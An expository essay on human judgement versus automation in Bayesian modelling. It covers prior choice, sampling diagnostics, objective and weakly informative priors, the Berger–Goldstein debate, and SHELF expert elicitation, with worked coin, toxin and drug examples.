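# Human judgement and automation in Bayesian modelling

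## The steps of a Bayesian analysis and what it means to automate them

Bayesian statistics is a way of learning from data in which probability distributions describe what an analyst knows about unknown quantities. The analyst writes down a starting distribution for the unknowns and a description of how the data arise from them, and a computer then updates the distribution using the observed data and the rules of probability. Analysts have traditionally decided what to estimate, which starting distribution and description of the data to use, what to check afterwards, and whether the answer is good enough to act on. The data alone do not determine these choices, and increasingly a default setting, a search algorithm or a language model makes some of them.

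### Prior, likelihood, posterior

The prior, p(θ), is the distribution that the analyst gives to the unknown quantities θ before using the present data y. The likelihood, p(y | θ), gives the probability of the data for each value of θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution of the unknowns after taking the data into account:

p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / p(y)

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. It is the probability that the model gives to the observed data, averaged over the prior:

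p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ

Within one model it only makes the posterior add up to 1, but analysts also use it to compare models. For predictions they need the posterior predictive distribution, which describes what new data ỹ would look like under the fitted model, averaged over the posterior:

p(ỹ | y) = ∫ p(ỹ | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

To find out how good the predictions are, an analyst can hold back N observations, fit the model to the rest, and see how much probability the fitted model gives to the ones it never saw. If θ₁ to θ_S are S random draws from the posterior, the held-out log predictive density is

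(1/N) Σₙ log [ (1/S) Σₛ p(ỹₙ | θₛ) ]

Higher is better. A forecast loses points for aiming at the wrong place and also for being too sure or too vague.

A coin lands heads 14 times in 20 tosses, and θ is its probability of heads. The Beta(a, b) distribution is a common prior for a proportion because it gives a posterior with a simple form, which here is Beta(a + 14, b + 6), with mean (a + 14)/(a + b + 20). Beta(1,1) is uniform over θ and gives a posterior mean of 15/22 = 0.68. Beta(50,50) is concentrated near one half, with as much weight as 100 earlier tosses split evenly, and gives 64/120 = 0.53. Two analysts using these priors could therefore see the same tosses and report, without either making an error, that the coin is lopsided or that it is nearly fair.

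The data barely help to choose between the two priors. The marginal likelihood of 14 heads is 0.048 under the first and 0.044 under the second. One more toss would not settle the choice either. The log predictive probability of a head is −0.38 under the first prior and −0.63 under the second, and that of a tail is −1.15 and −0.76. Knowing where the coin came from would help. With 1,400 heads in 2,000 tosses, the choice would hardly matter, because the posterior means would be 0.70 and 0.69.

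### How software computes a posterior

A probabilistic program is a Bayesian model written as code that software can fit. The most relevant systems here are Stan, PyMC and NumPyro. For the coin, the program needs two statements, one assigning θ its Beta prior and one specifying a binomial distribution for the number of heads. The user writes the model and the software supplies the fitting algorithm, so the user can change an assumption by editing a line and rerunning the program.

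The coin's posterior has a formula, but for most models nobody can solve the integrals, so the software draws samples instead. It starts a chain at some value of θ and moves it step by step, using a rule that makes the time spent in each region proportional to that region's posterior probability. During warmup, the chain moves away from its arbitrary starting point and the software tunes the step size. The draws after warmup approximate the posterior, and averages over them replace the integrals. Stan's method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uses the slope of the posterior density to move efficiently. Users normally run four or more chains in parallel.

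Sampler diagnostics help detect when this process has failed. R-hat measures whether the chains give similar results. It should be close to 1, and *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) recommends a limit of 1.01. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision as the chain's correlated draws. Divergences mark places where the sampler could not follow the shape of the posterior and may have missed part of it.

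Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025), in *Statistical Workflow*, show what such a warning can mean. Their data come from 20 rats, five at each of four doses of a toxin, and their model makes the log-odds of death a straight line in the logarithm of the dose, with flat priors. The model fitted the real data well. They then simulated 100 new datasets from it with a true slope of 10.5, and on one of these the fit gave an R-hat of 1.48, an effective sample size of 7 and an average slope of about 95,000. In that dataset only one dose had killed some rats but not others, so neither the data nor the flat prior kept the slope from growing without limit. They fixed this with a prior that keeps the slope mostly below 10. At a slope of 10, multiplying the dose by 2.7 raises the chance of death from 1% to 99%, which they judged to be at the edge of what is plausible for a toxin. The software detected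 the problem automatically, but fixing it required this judgement about toxins, and the resulting prior also lowered the estimated slope on the real data from 10.5 to 6.4.

The diagnostics also cannot catch a program that computes correctly but encodes a different model from the one its author intended, as the 2020 paper points out.

In a hierarchical model, the parameters of several groups share a common distribution, which the software estimates along with the parameters themselves. With ten coins from one mint, an analyst could treat each coin separately, combine all the tosses, or let each coin have its own θ drawn from a distribution for the mint. The last option is called partial pooling. The estimate for a coin with few tosses moves towards the mint's average, while the estimate for a coin with many tosses depends mostly on that coin's own data. The other nine coins then provide some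 of the information that the Beta(50,50) prior provided above.

### The workflow, and where the choices are

Fitting one model once is a small part of what analysts do. Gelman and colleagues wrote the 2020 paper to describe the rest, and in 2026 eleven authors expanded it into a book. The book's website, *Bayesian Workflow book* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026), describes it as "not a checklist or cookbook". Part of the purpose was to record habits that experts had never written down. A blog post on a companion journal issue, *15 new articles on statistical workflow* (2026), calls much of what the best practitioners do "tacit knowledge", which is hard to turn into rules. The steps below run from question to report, though real analyses repeatedly return to earlier steps.

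The first step is to choose the question. For the rats, it was what dose kills half of them, because a Swiss regulation of 1983 sorted chemicals into hazard categories by that number. Once the software has draws of the model's two coefficients, it can calculate this dose in one line, but the reason to calculate it came from the regulation. This step also includes deciding what to measure and which records to exclude, and published analyses often pass over these decisions.

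Choosing a model usually means adapting one that has worked on a similar problem. This could be fairly mechanical, and the 2020 paper notes that a program for automatic data analysis would need a stock of templates too. Working out how the data connect to the question is harder. Gelman and colleagues simulated 500 students, with a treatment that added 10 points to the final exam score of anyone who received it. Weaker students were more likely to receive it. Comparing the two groups' averages gave an effect of −13.8, while a linear regression that adjusted for the midterm score gave 9.7. When they simulated a curved relation between the two exams, the same regression gave 7.3. Software can run any of these analyses, but with real data nobody knows the true effect to check the estimates against.

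Software can simulate datasets from any candidate prior and display what it implies, but a person still has to notice when the result is absurd. The 2020 paper mentions a prior on air pollution that produced air denser than a black hole. The paper ranks priors from flat to specifically informative, and choosing a level means choosing how much subject knowledge to include. The book uses more informative priors than its authors' earlier textbook did. *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book* (2026), a post introducing it, gives as one reason that prior knowledge often carries about as much information as the experiment itself. If that is right, the coin is a fairly typical case. The next section considers whether a default rule could choose how informative a prior should be.

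Fitting is the most mechanical step, but it sometimes requires judgement. In a model of a planet's orbit, some chains got stuck on solutions in which the planet circles several times too often, and those chains took up to a thousand times longer to run. The modellers moved the starting points only after working out from the physics that the stray solutions carried almost no probability. In 2020 they wrote that "there is no fully automated computation that yields perfect results", at least across the range of models that people care about. Software could still be reliable on ordinary models without guaranteeing perfect results on all of them.

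Checking means comparing the fitted model with the data, for instance by simulating data from the posterior predictive distribution and looking for differences. The simulation is automatic, but according to Gelman and colleagues, there is no general way to decide which features to compare or when a failed check calls for a new model. In a survey about arsenic in Bangladeshi wells, one of their models predicted badly for 10 to 15 households that did not want to switch wells despite very high arsenic levels. They kept the model. More elaborate models fitted better but did not change what anyone should do about the wells.

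Modellers may revise a model because it fails a check or simply because they don't believe its result. In 2020, *The Economist*'s election forecast gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the national vote. The modellers thought this was too high, so they went through the code and found bugs that testing on three past elections had missed. They fixed the bugs and strengthened the correlations between states, which brought the forecast to 98%. They admit that if the first number had looked reasonable, they might never have gone back and found the bugs.

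Software computes the scores used to compare models, but the choice of score can determine which model ranks highest. Suppose the data determine all k parameters of a model precisely. Widening each prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 hardly changes the model's predictions, but it divides the marginal likelihood by roughly 10 to the power k. With five parameters that is a factor of 100,000, produced by a decision that most analysts would make without much thought. Scoring models by their predictions on held-out data avoids this problem, and the authors prefer it.

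The report presents the posterior in a form readers can use. For the toxin, nearly all of the posterior for the lethal dose fell within hazard category 4, so the researchers saw no need for further experiments. If the posterior had straddled a boundary between categories, the same software would have produced an equally tidy graph, but someone would have had to decide whether to pay for more experiments on rats.

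### From manual to fully automated

From here on, an analysis has an expert in the loop if someone with statistical or subject knowledge makes or approves at least one modelling choice before anyone uses the result. It is fully automated if nobody makes a modelling choice after the question and data are supplied. Several arrangements lie between doing everything by hand and full automation.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What a person does |
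|---|---|---|
| Manual | Arithmetic at most | Makes every choice, including how to compute |
| Automated computation only | Samples the posterior and reports diagnostics | Chooses question, model, prior, checks and revisions |
| Default settings | Also fills in what the user leaves blank, often the prior | Chooses the model and keeps or overrides the defaults |
| Automated proposals with human approval | Suggests models, priors or checks | Accepts, edits or refuses each one before it takes effect |
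| Human review of the finished result | Carries out the whole analysis | Examines the choices at the end and can send them back |
| Fully automated | Carries out the whole analysis | Supplies the question and the data |

Approving a modelling choice, such as a prior, counts as making it, because the person could have refused. Review at the end counts for the same reason, provided the reviewer looks at the modelling choices and not just at the conclusion. The reviewer therefore needs a record of those choices. Sun, Gordon and Ge (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems for Traceable Bayesian Workflow*, describe a system of agents (language models that write and run code in a loop) that documents every modelling decision along with the final model.

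Some analyses fit neither definition. The blog post *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* (2024) describes a hypothetical beginner who can get help from a rule-driven assistant with multiple-choice questions, a human consultant, or a language model. If the beginner clicks "accept" on whatever the assistant or the language model recommends, the analysis is not fully automated, because a person has approved the choices, but no expert took part. This is probably common.

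An agent that works alone from a person's written instructions is a harder case. In *AutoStan*, Dürr (2026) gave a coding agent a dataset and let it write a Stan model, run it, read the held-out score and the diagnostics, and keep or undo each change. The agent, which Dürr calls autonomous, follows a 56-line file that makes the held-out score the only measure of quality, lists strategies to consider (other likelihoods, more or fewer levels of hierarchy, tighter priors), specifies a deliberately simple first model, and ends the run after three failures in a row or 20 attempts.

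By the definition above, this is fully automated. The file mentions no particular dataset and is the same for every dataset, so, as with a default setting, its author's judgement doesn't respond to individual cases. It would not be fully automated if the author wrote the file with a particular dataset in mind. A line saying "these are counts, use a Poisson likelihood" would be a person's modelling choice, whichever file it was in. So would a line that somebody added after a disappointing run before starting the agent again.

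Full automation, on this definition, depends on whether a person decides anything about the case at hand, not on how much expertise went into the system beforehand. One could object that this makes full automation too easy to claim, because an expert could write everything they know into the instruction file. People are heading that way. *Alchemize* (2026), a blog post about a PyMC project to build models with a language model, looks forward to a "textbook sized set of skills" for agents. But Stan's sampler also contains many expert decisions, and nobody thinks that running it puts those experts in the loop. That expertise can still affect the result a good deal. On one synthetic dataset, Dürr's agent, told to care only about the held-out score, ended with a model that beat the true data-generating process on the test data, which Dürr attributes to mild overfitting. Another instruction file,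 skills.cat's *bayesian workflow*, includes instructions to criticise the model and to test whether the conclusions depend on the prior.

Even a detailed file leaves choices to the agent. In one AutoStan run, R-hat reached 1.52, a convergence warning much like the one with the simulated rats. The model had one component for outliers and another for the rest of the data, and the sampler could not distinguish them. The agent resolved this by fixing the spread of the outliers at 10, a value it chose by inspecting the data. The file contained no instruction to do this, and no person approved it.

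## Whether a rule can choose the prior

In the coin example, two analysts with the same 20 tosses reported posterior means of 0.68 and 0.53 because they started from different priors. An old argument for choosing the prior by a formal rule is that the result of an analysis should not depend on who carries it out. Such a rule takes a model as input and returns a prior, so everyone would get the same prior for a given model. If the argument works, software could choose the prior without an expert.

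James Berger, a statistician at Duke University, has for decades defended a version of the view that a rule can choose the prior. Part of his argument in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Berger 2004), an early version of an article published in 2006, is sociological. Scientists come to statistics largely because they want objective validation of their work, and drug regulators would rather not rely on the opinions of scientists who mostly work for the drug's maker. But Berger also grants that other subjective choices, such as how to build the model, typically affect the answer much more than the prior does. Results would therefore still depend on the analyst even with a perfect rule for priors.

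Two analysts may disagree because one has seen the mint's quality records and the other hasn't. Their answers should then differ, and a rule that forces them to agree ignores the records. The argument for a rule is strongest when nobody has relevant information, or when nobody can agree on what the information is.

### The Jeffreys prior for a coin

The simplest rule is to use a flat prior, but this gives everybody the same prior only if they all describe the unknown in the same way. A prior that is flat in θ, the probability of heads, is not flat in the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), but peaks where the log-odds are zero. After 14 heads in 20 tosses, the posterior mean of θ is 0.68 for an analyst who puts a flat prior on θ and 0.70 for one who puts a flat prior on the log-odds.

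The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys found a rule without this defect. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can be expected to distinguish θ from nearby values. For y heads in n tosses, the log-likelihood is

log p(y | θ) = y log θ + (n − y) log(1 − θ) + constant

and its second derivative with respect to θ is −y/θ² − (n − y)/(1 − θ)². The Fisher information is minus the average of this over possible data. Since y averages nθ,

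I(θ) = n/θ + n/(1 − θ) = n / [θ(1 − θ)]

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ) ∝ θ^(−1/2) (1 − θ)^(−1/2)

Jeffreys's rule makes the prior proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. For a binomial proportion θ, this gives the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution. If an analyst switches from θ to another scale φ, the Fisher information is multiplied by (dθ/dφ)² and its square root by |dθ/dφ|, which is how a probability density changes. Everyone who applies the rule to the same model therefore gets the same prior, whichever scale they work on.

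After 14 heads in 20 tosses, the Jeffreys prior gives a Beta(14.5, 6.5) posterior, with a mean of 0.69 and a 96% probability that the coin favours heads. The Beta(50,50) prior from the earlier example gives 77%. The Jeffreys prior carries only as much weight as one earlier toss, half heads and half tails, so the data dominate it. It is still an odd description of a coin, because it gives a 41% probability that the coin lands on the same side more than nine times in ten, far more than experience with coins supports.

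The rule also requires the likelihood, including the plan for when to stop the experiment, which a person has to supply. Suppose the analyst had planned to toss until the sixth tail, and this took 20 tosses. The Fisher information is then proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)²], the posterior becomes Beta(14.5, 6), and the mean rises from 0.69 to 0.71, although the results of the tosses are unchanged. Berger accepts such discrepancies for the sake of objectivity and calls them extremely minor in practice, as this one is.

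### Reference priors and the order of the parameters

Jeffreys's rule works less well with several unknowns. José Bernardo proposed reference priors in 1979 partly for this reason, and Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, gave them a general definition. They start from the information that the data would add. For any prior, one can calculate how far the posterior is expected to move away from it, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

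expected value over data x of ∫ p(θ | x) log [p(θ | x) / p(θ)] dθ

The reference prior maximizes the information that the data are expected to provide about the parameter, in the limit where the experiment is repeated forever. In regular problems with one parameter, it is the Jeffreys prior, so the prior for the coin is again Beta(1/2, 1/2).

When a model has several parameters, the reference prior method takes them one at a time, so someone has to choose the order. Simpson, Rue and colleagues (2014), in *Penalising model component complexity*, point out that this can become farcical. The probabilities of m categories can be ordered in m! ways, or 720 for the six faces of a die, and the posterior can depend strongly on which order the analyst picks. The prior also depends on which quantity the analyst wants to estimate. Berger notes that for normally distributed data, the reference prior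 for the mean differs from the one for the mean divided by the standard deviation. Adding a component to the model means deriving the prior again, which is awkward for people who build models piece by piece.

Reference priors are often improper, meaning that their total probability is infinite. Bayes' rule may still give a proper posterior, but that doesn't make the posterior trustworthy. Berger and colleagues discuss an example in which θ is a positive whole number and the observation x is equally likely to be 2θ, 2θ + 1, or half of θ rounded down. After observing x = 5, θ must be 2, 10 or 11. A flat prior gives each a probability of one third, so the pair {10, 11} gets two thirds. But the corresponding pair for any x, {2x, 2x + 1}, contains the true θ only when x is half of θ rounded down, which happens a third of the time. An interval with a stated probability of 67% thus has a coverage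 of 33%. A prior proportional to 1/θ has the right coverage. The formal theory includes a test that the flat prior fails here, but an analyst who uses a flat prior out of habit would not run it.

### Defaults that contain some knowledge

Another tradition builds a little general knowledge into the default prior instead of trying to represent ignorance. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) proposes such a default. In logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a yes-or-no outcome, a typical change in an input rarely shifts the log-odds by as much as 5, which would move a probability from 1% to 50% or from 50% to 99%. The procedure therefore rescales each non-binary input to have a standard deviation of 0.5, then gives each coefficient a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails,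 with centre 0 and scale 2.5.

The Cauchy default needs no information about the particular application, and it solves a common technical problem. When some combination of inputs predicts the outcome perfectly, the maximum likelihood estimate of a coefficient is infinite, and analysts often respond by deleting the strongest predictor. With the Cauchy default, the posterior always peaks at finite coefficient values. However, *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) shows that with such data the posterior mean exists only under certain conditions, and software will still print an average of its draws when the mean doesn't exist.

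The number 5 is a human judgement, made by people who had seen many regressions, mostly in social science. Gelman and colleagues tested the prior's predictions on a collection of datasets, which is better support than most defaults have. They also call the prior a "starting point or placeholder". They gave the constant term a much wider prior than the other coefficients because in some fields, such as the epidemiology of rare diseases, an average person's risk may be well below 1%.

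Simpson and colleagues develop R-INLA, a package for fitting hierarchical models. They could either make users specify every prior or supply defaults, which by their own account they had picked "partly out of the blue". Their penalised-complexity priors replace those defaults with a procedure. The user first names a base model, the simplest version of a component. The distance from the base model to a more flexible version is d = √(2 × Kullback–Leibler divergence). An exponential prior on d makes the density fall by the same factor with each equal step away from the base. The user then sets the rate of that prior by choosing a value U that some interpretable quantity should exceed only with a small probability α.

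For ten coins from one mint, let σ be the standard deviation of their log-odds of heads. The natural base model is σ = 0, where all the coins are alike. The recipe gives σ an exponential prior with rate −ln(α)/U, where α is the probability the user assigns to σ exceeding U. A user who thinks there is a 1% chance that σ exceeds 0.5 gets a rate of 9.2 and an average σ of 0.11. If σ is 0.5 and the average coin is fair, a coin one standard deviation above average lands heads 62% of the time, so a person could judge whether σ is likely to exceed 0.5 by thinking about how much real coins vary.

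Here people choose both the scale and the base model, though the second choice is less obvious. For a quantity that changes over time, the simplest version may assume either no dependence between one moment and the next or no change at all, and Simpson and colleagues let the choice depend on the application. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Some comments about "Penalising model component complexity"*, object that "base model" and "model component" are conceptual notions with no mathematical definition, and doubt that the recipe can produce reference priors on new foundations. That is a good objection to calling the recipe a fully formal rule, but it matters less to someone who only wants a default that requires one intelligible number.

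### Where the rules fail

Improper priors fail most clearly when an analyst compares models. The usual Bayesian tool is the Bayes factor, the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. Suppose an analyst compares a fair coin with a coin of unknown bias, using a flat prior of height c on the log-odds. The height cancels from the posterior but not from the marginal likelihood, so raising c from 1 to 1,000 multiplies the evidence for bias by 1,000. Because c is arbitrary, the Bayes factor is undefined. A very wide proper prior only hides the problem, because the marginal likelihood still depends on the prior's width. In *Rejoinder*, Berger (2006) says that diffuse priors are usually safe in model comparison only for parameters that the models have in common, where the height cancels. For other parameters, the 2004 version settles for agreed conventions.

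Estimation can also go wrong, even with a large sample. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, reanalyse a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the share of girls was 8 percentage points higher among the children of the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a flat prior, the probability that the true effect is positive is 99.2%. But the share of girls at birth is very stable, and known differences between groups are around half a percentage point or less. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 points gives a posterior mean of 0.007 points and lowers the probability of a positive effect to about 53%. The flat prior would have done little harm in a study of effects of 5 points or more, so judging whether a prior is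 harmless requires subject knowledge about the size of the effects.

In a model with many parameters, a prior can look modest for each coefficient separately but be absurd for all of them together. Suppose a logistic regression has inputs coded +1 or −1 and each coefficient has a normal prior with standard deviation 1. With one input, the model almost never predicts a probability outside the range from 1% to 99%. With 100 inputs, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 10 and about 65% of the prior predictions fall outside that range, so the once vague prior now strongly implies that most outcomes are close to certain. Gelman and colleagues showed this effect by simulation in *Bayesian workflow*.

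Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, trace the absurd air pollution levels mentioned earlier to conventional vague priors, such as a normal with variance 100 for the coefficients. They were using 2,980 ground monitors to calibrate satellite estimates of fine particles. They then chose tighter priors, based on the knowledge that the satellite estimates are reasonably accurate, which suggests a line with intercept 0 and slope 1. Even the tighter priors could generate concentrations above 22,000 micrograms per cubic metre, and they consider these priors only weakly informative.

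A better rule can fix part of this. *To select or not to select* (Riha, Lindgren and colleagues, 2026) proposes "predictively consistent" priors, which keep the spread of a model's prior predictions stable as the model grows. In the regression above, that means dividing a fixed total variance among the coefficients. *Logistic regression models* (2025) does a similar calculation for a model with two coefficients. It gives each coefficient half of π²/3, the variance of the log-odds when a probability is uniform. With 15 observations, the mean squared error was about a tenth of that under a vague prior with standard deviation 1,000.

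In Riha and colleagues' simulations, large models with consistent priors usually predicted at least as well as smaller models chosen for their performance. They conclude that when dropping variables improves predictions, the prior may be at fault. Software could apply a rule for setting such priors automatically, but it could not always determine which coefficients should share the variance. In the paper's example of a randomised trial, researchers had separate prior knowledge about the treatment effect, and the model predicted worse when its prior wrongly tied this coefficient to the others.

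### Berger and Goldstein

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published Berger's article alongside Michael Goldstein's *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, with comments and replies. Goldstein, of Durham University, argued that the subjectivist approach is the only feasible one for many important practical problems.

Berger's best example began in 1999, when a psychiatrist named Mossman phoned to ask for an interval for the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease. This probability depends on how common the disease is, how often the test detects it, and how often it gives a false alarm. Berger suggested a Jeffreys prior for each of these three proportions, which gives three Beta posteriors. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 random draws from these posteriors. Mossman had the method working in a spreadsheet within hours. In simulations with samples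 of 20, its coverage was between 94.4% and 95.3% in the three settings that Berger reports, while the coverage of a standard log-odds method ranged from 95.6% to 99.8%. An expert prior for every disease and every test would have taken far more work and training. The conditions were favourable, though, because nobody disputed the model, it had only three unknowns, and there were data on each.

In large problems, Berger would spend the experts' limited time on the model. In studies of complex computer models, his team handled about 15 unknowns by objective methods for every one that needed expert opinion. He thinks readers can check a standard prior faster than a personal one, because papers almost never describe an elicitation fully enough to judge. He worries most about "the 99% of statistical users" who will never be sophisticated Bayesians, and thinks that if they are going to pick the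 vague option in a menu anyway, it should be a good one.

In the reply in *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, Goldstein (2006) objects to the label "objective", but not to convenient priors. People value objective judgements because the evidence behind them should convince any reasonable person. An analysis is objective in this sense if every reasonable prior leads to roughly the same conclusion, and choosing the prior by formula does not bring this about. Goldstein compares the label to a money-back guarantee that pays no refund but impresses customers, and suggests "formal Bayes" instead.

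Goldstein also distinguishes a full analysis, in which the problem deserves every effort and the analyst justifies each judgement, from a limited one, in which time or skill is short or the problem is less important. Good average performance is a reasonable aim for a limited analysis but can mislead in a full one. Suppose a mass of evidence on similar drugs suggests that a new drug is dangerous, and a procedure that ignores this evidence declares it safe. A regulator would hardly license the drug because the procedure is right 95% of the time across unrelated drugs.

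Both arguments concern inexpert users. Berger says that they cannot produce a careful prior of their own, and Goldstein that they are the people who will misread "objective". Both can be true, and together they favour offering good defaults under a more modest name. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought it very likely that the two would reach similar conclusions from the same data. In his reply, Berger even calls himself "a complete subjective Bayesian" in his philosophy of reasoning. They still disagree about important problems with little data, where the prior determines the answer. Goldstein has the better case there, because agreeing on a formula adds no information about the drug.

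### Other words for "objective" and "subjective"

In *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, Gelman and Hennig (2015) propose replacing "objectivity" with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and "subjectivity" with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context dependence. The old words are opposites, so an analyst has to choose between them, but an analysis can have all six of the new virtues, although some can conflict. Someone who sets a tuning parameter to 2.5, to use their example, should explain how the value serves the aims of the analysis or link it to past data, rather than defend it as a belief. By this standard the Cauchy prior does fairly well, since its inventors explained the scale and tested it, while a flat prior chosen to avoid explanation does badly.

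*Some discussions on the Read Paper "Beyond subjective and objective in statistics"* (Celeux, Jewson and colleagues, 2017) collects friendly but doubtful responses. Christian Robert did not see consensus as a necessary virtue and called the proposal "far too idealistic", because most users cannot or will not spell out their assumptions, and people can only report the choices they know they made. He also defended automated reference priors, arguing that an objective analysis need not always reach the same conclusion and that its value lies in deriving the prior automatically relative to a stated model. Gilles Celeux doubted that complex Bayesian models can be transparent without demanding checks of how the results change with the prior. Jack Jewson added that using Bayes' rule is itself a choice when the model is wrong, because the rule scores parameter values in a way that puts great weight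 on rare events, and an analyst may care more about ordinary ones. Jean-Michel Marin, Julie Josse and Robert blamed software defaults for letting untrained users believe they have carried out "the" statistical analysis.

An automated system could meet some of these objections better than people do. It can record every setting, including ones a human analyst would forget, and rerun the model under 50 priors overnight, which makes Celeux's checks much less work. But transparency in Gelman and Hennig's sense also requires reasons, and a log entry such as "scale = 2.5" doesn't include any. If someone fixes the rule before seeing the data, the system has a kind of impartiality because it cannot adjust the prior to get a preferred answer, although the person who chooses among the rules still can. Consensus is harder because Gelman and Hennig use the word to mean taking account of existing knowledge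 and giving others grounds to agree, and a shared default can produce identical results without either.

Software can partly check a model's correspondence to reality. It can test predictions on held-out data, and it can flag simulated pollution levels above a limit if someone has supplied the limit. It can also run the analysis from several perspectives once it has a list of them. The rules in this section are weakest on context. Jeffreys's formula returns Beta(1/2, 1/2) for a coin, a drug trial or the sex of a newborn, because it uses only the likelihood. To choose a better prior for the newborn's sex, a system would need the birth records or someone who knows what is in them.

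## Eliciting a prior from human experts

Elicitation turns what experts know into a probability distribution. For example, there are no data on the effect of an untested drug, but doctors who have worked with similar drugs may know a good deal about it, though seldom in the form of a distribution. According to *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021), most people cannot express what they know as probabilities, and will give numbers if asked, but perhaps after very superficial thinking. Statisticians have therefore written protocols that divide the task into questions an expert can answer and give the expert several chances to notice a mistake.

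One of the most widely used methods of expert elicitation is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of documents, templates and software by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, reports that over half of the publications it reviewed used some version of SHELF.

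### How a SHELF elicitation works

Much of the work comes before the meeting. The organisers define the quantities and choose the experts. Choosing experts can be hard when few people have relevant experience. *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials* describes a trial in a very rare childhood disease, where the organisers accepted consultants who had treated at least one case every two years on average. Organisers also prepare a dossier of the published evidence. In *Uncertainty representation for early phase clinical test evaluations* (2020), the organisers and the experts compiled it together.

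At the meeting, a facilitator teaches the experts some probability and lets them practise on a toy problem. The experts then describe their experience and declare their interests. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) worked with three specialists to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Two of the three had helped write the trial's grant application.

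Next, each expert privately gives five numbers for each quantity: a minimum, a maximum, a median and two quartiles. The expert should think the truth is as likely to be above the median as below it, and the quartiles split each half into two equally likely parts. Starting with the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thinks of. In an experiment from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 when it had stopped at 65. An expert who names a median first may likewise stay too close to it when giving the quartiles.

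Software then fits a distribution to the numbers. Suppose a cardiologist's median estimate is that a new drug will lower blood pressure by 5 points, with quartiles of 3 and 7. In a normal distribution the quartiles lie 0.6745 standard deviations from the median, so the fitted standard deviation is 2/0.6745 = 2.97, and the middle 90% runs from 0.1 to 9.9. The facilitator asks the cardiologist whether there is really one chance in 20 that the drug has almost no effect or raises blood pressure, and one in 20 that it lowers blood pressure by more than 9.9 points. If the cardiologist finds 9.9 far too high and moves the quartiles to 3.5 and 6.5, the interval shrinks to 1.3 to 8.7.

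This feedback matters most when the shape of the distribution is in doubt. If her quartiles were 3 and 8, no normal distribution would match her median and both quartiles. The closest one gives a 90% interval from −0.8 to 11.4, while a log-normal, which fits better, gives 1.5 to 16.3 and rules out the drug raising blood pressure. As Mikkola and colleagues point out, the analyst usually chooses the family of distributions, and so can decide, without asking the cardiologist, whether the prior allows for harm.

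Once each expert has a distribution, the facilitator shows them all to the group and asks the experts to explain their differences. Full agreement may be impossible, so the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion and seeing all the evidence. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) recommends asking the group for probabilities rather than quartiles at this stage, because they suit a discussion better. The group sees the resulting curve, corrects it if necessary, and leaves the kind of written record that Berger found missing from most papers.

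### Asking about data instead of parameters

The cardiologist could answer because an effect on blood pressure means something outside the model. The slope in the rat model from the first section is the change in the log-odds of death per unit of log dose, and a toxicologist would struggle to give quartiles for it. But she could say how many rats she expects to die at a given dose. Expecting half to die at one dose and 90% at twice that dose implies a slope of log(9)/log(2) ≈ 3.2. Her uncertainty about the deaths can then give a prior for the model's two coefficients.

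Questions about data add a complication, because data vary by chance even when the parameter is known exactly. Suppose someone is 95% sure that 100 tosses of a coin will give between 40 and 60 heads. This answer implies certainty that the coin is fair, even though it sounds cautious. Chance alone produces that range with a perfectly fair coin. An interval from 30 to 70 corresponds roughly to a Beta(15,15) prior. The software has to separate chance variation from uncertainty about the parameter, and the expert has to understand that the question includes both.

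Williams and colleagues used observable data to check judgements about parameters. Their program used each specialist's medians to draw 100 imaginary patients, coloured by their results on the old and new tests. A specialist who thought the picture looked wrong could see which number to change.

### Why so few analysts use elicitation

Mikkola and colleagues classify elicitation methods along seven dimensions. SHELF is fairly easy to place on them:

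| Dimension | What varies between methods | SHELF |
|---|---|---|
| The prior | One parameter or several jointly; a standard family or a free-form curve | Usually one quantity at a time, with a standard family |
| The model | Made for one type of model or usable with many | Usable with many |
| The questions | About parameters or about observable data | Either, if the experts understand the quantity |
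| Interpretation of the answers | Fit a curve to them, or treat them as noisy data about the expert's beliefs | Fits a curve |
| Computation | From almost none to repeated simulation from the model | Very little |
| Interaction | One expert or several; fixed questions or ones that depend on earlier answers | Usually several experts, who discuss their answers |
| The expert's abilities | How much subject knowledge and statistics the method assumes | Subject knowledge, with training in probability |

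The row on interpretation covers contradictory answers. If the cardiologist gives an upper quartile of 7 and later a 40% chance that the effect exceeds 7, a curve-fitting method finds the curve closest to both answers. In the approach Mikkola and colleagues call supra-Bayesian, the analyst starts with a distribution over what the cardiologist might believe, assumes that her answers contain some error, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule.

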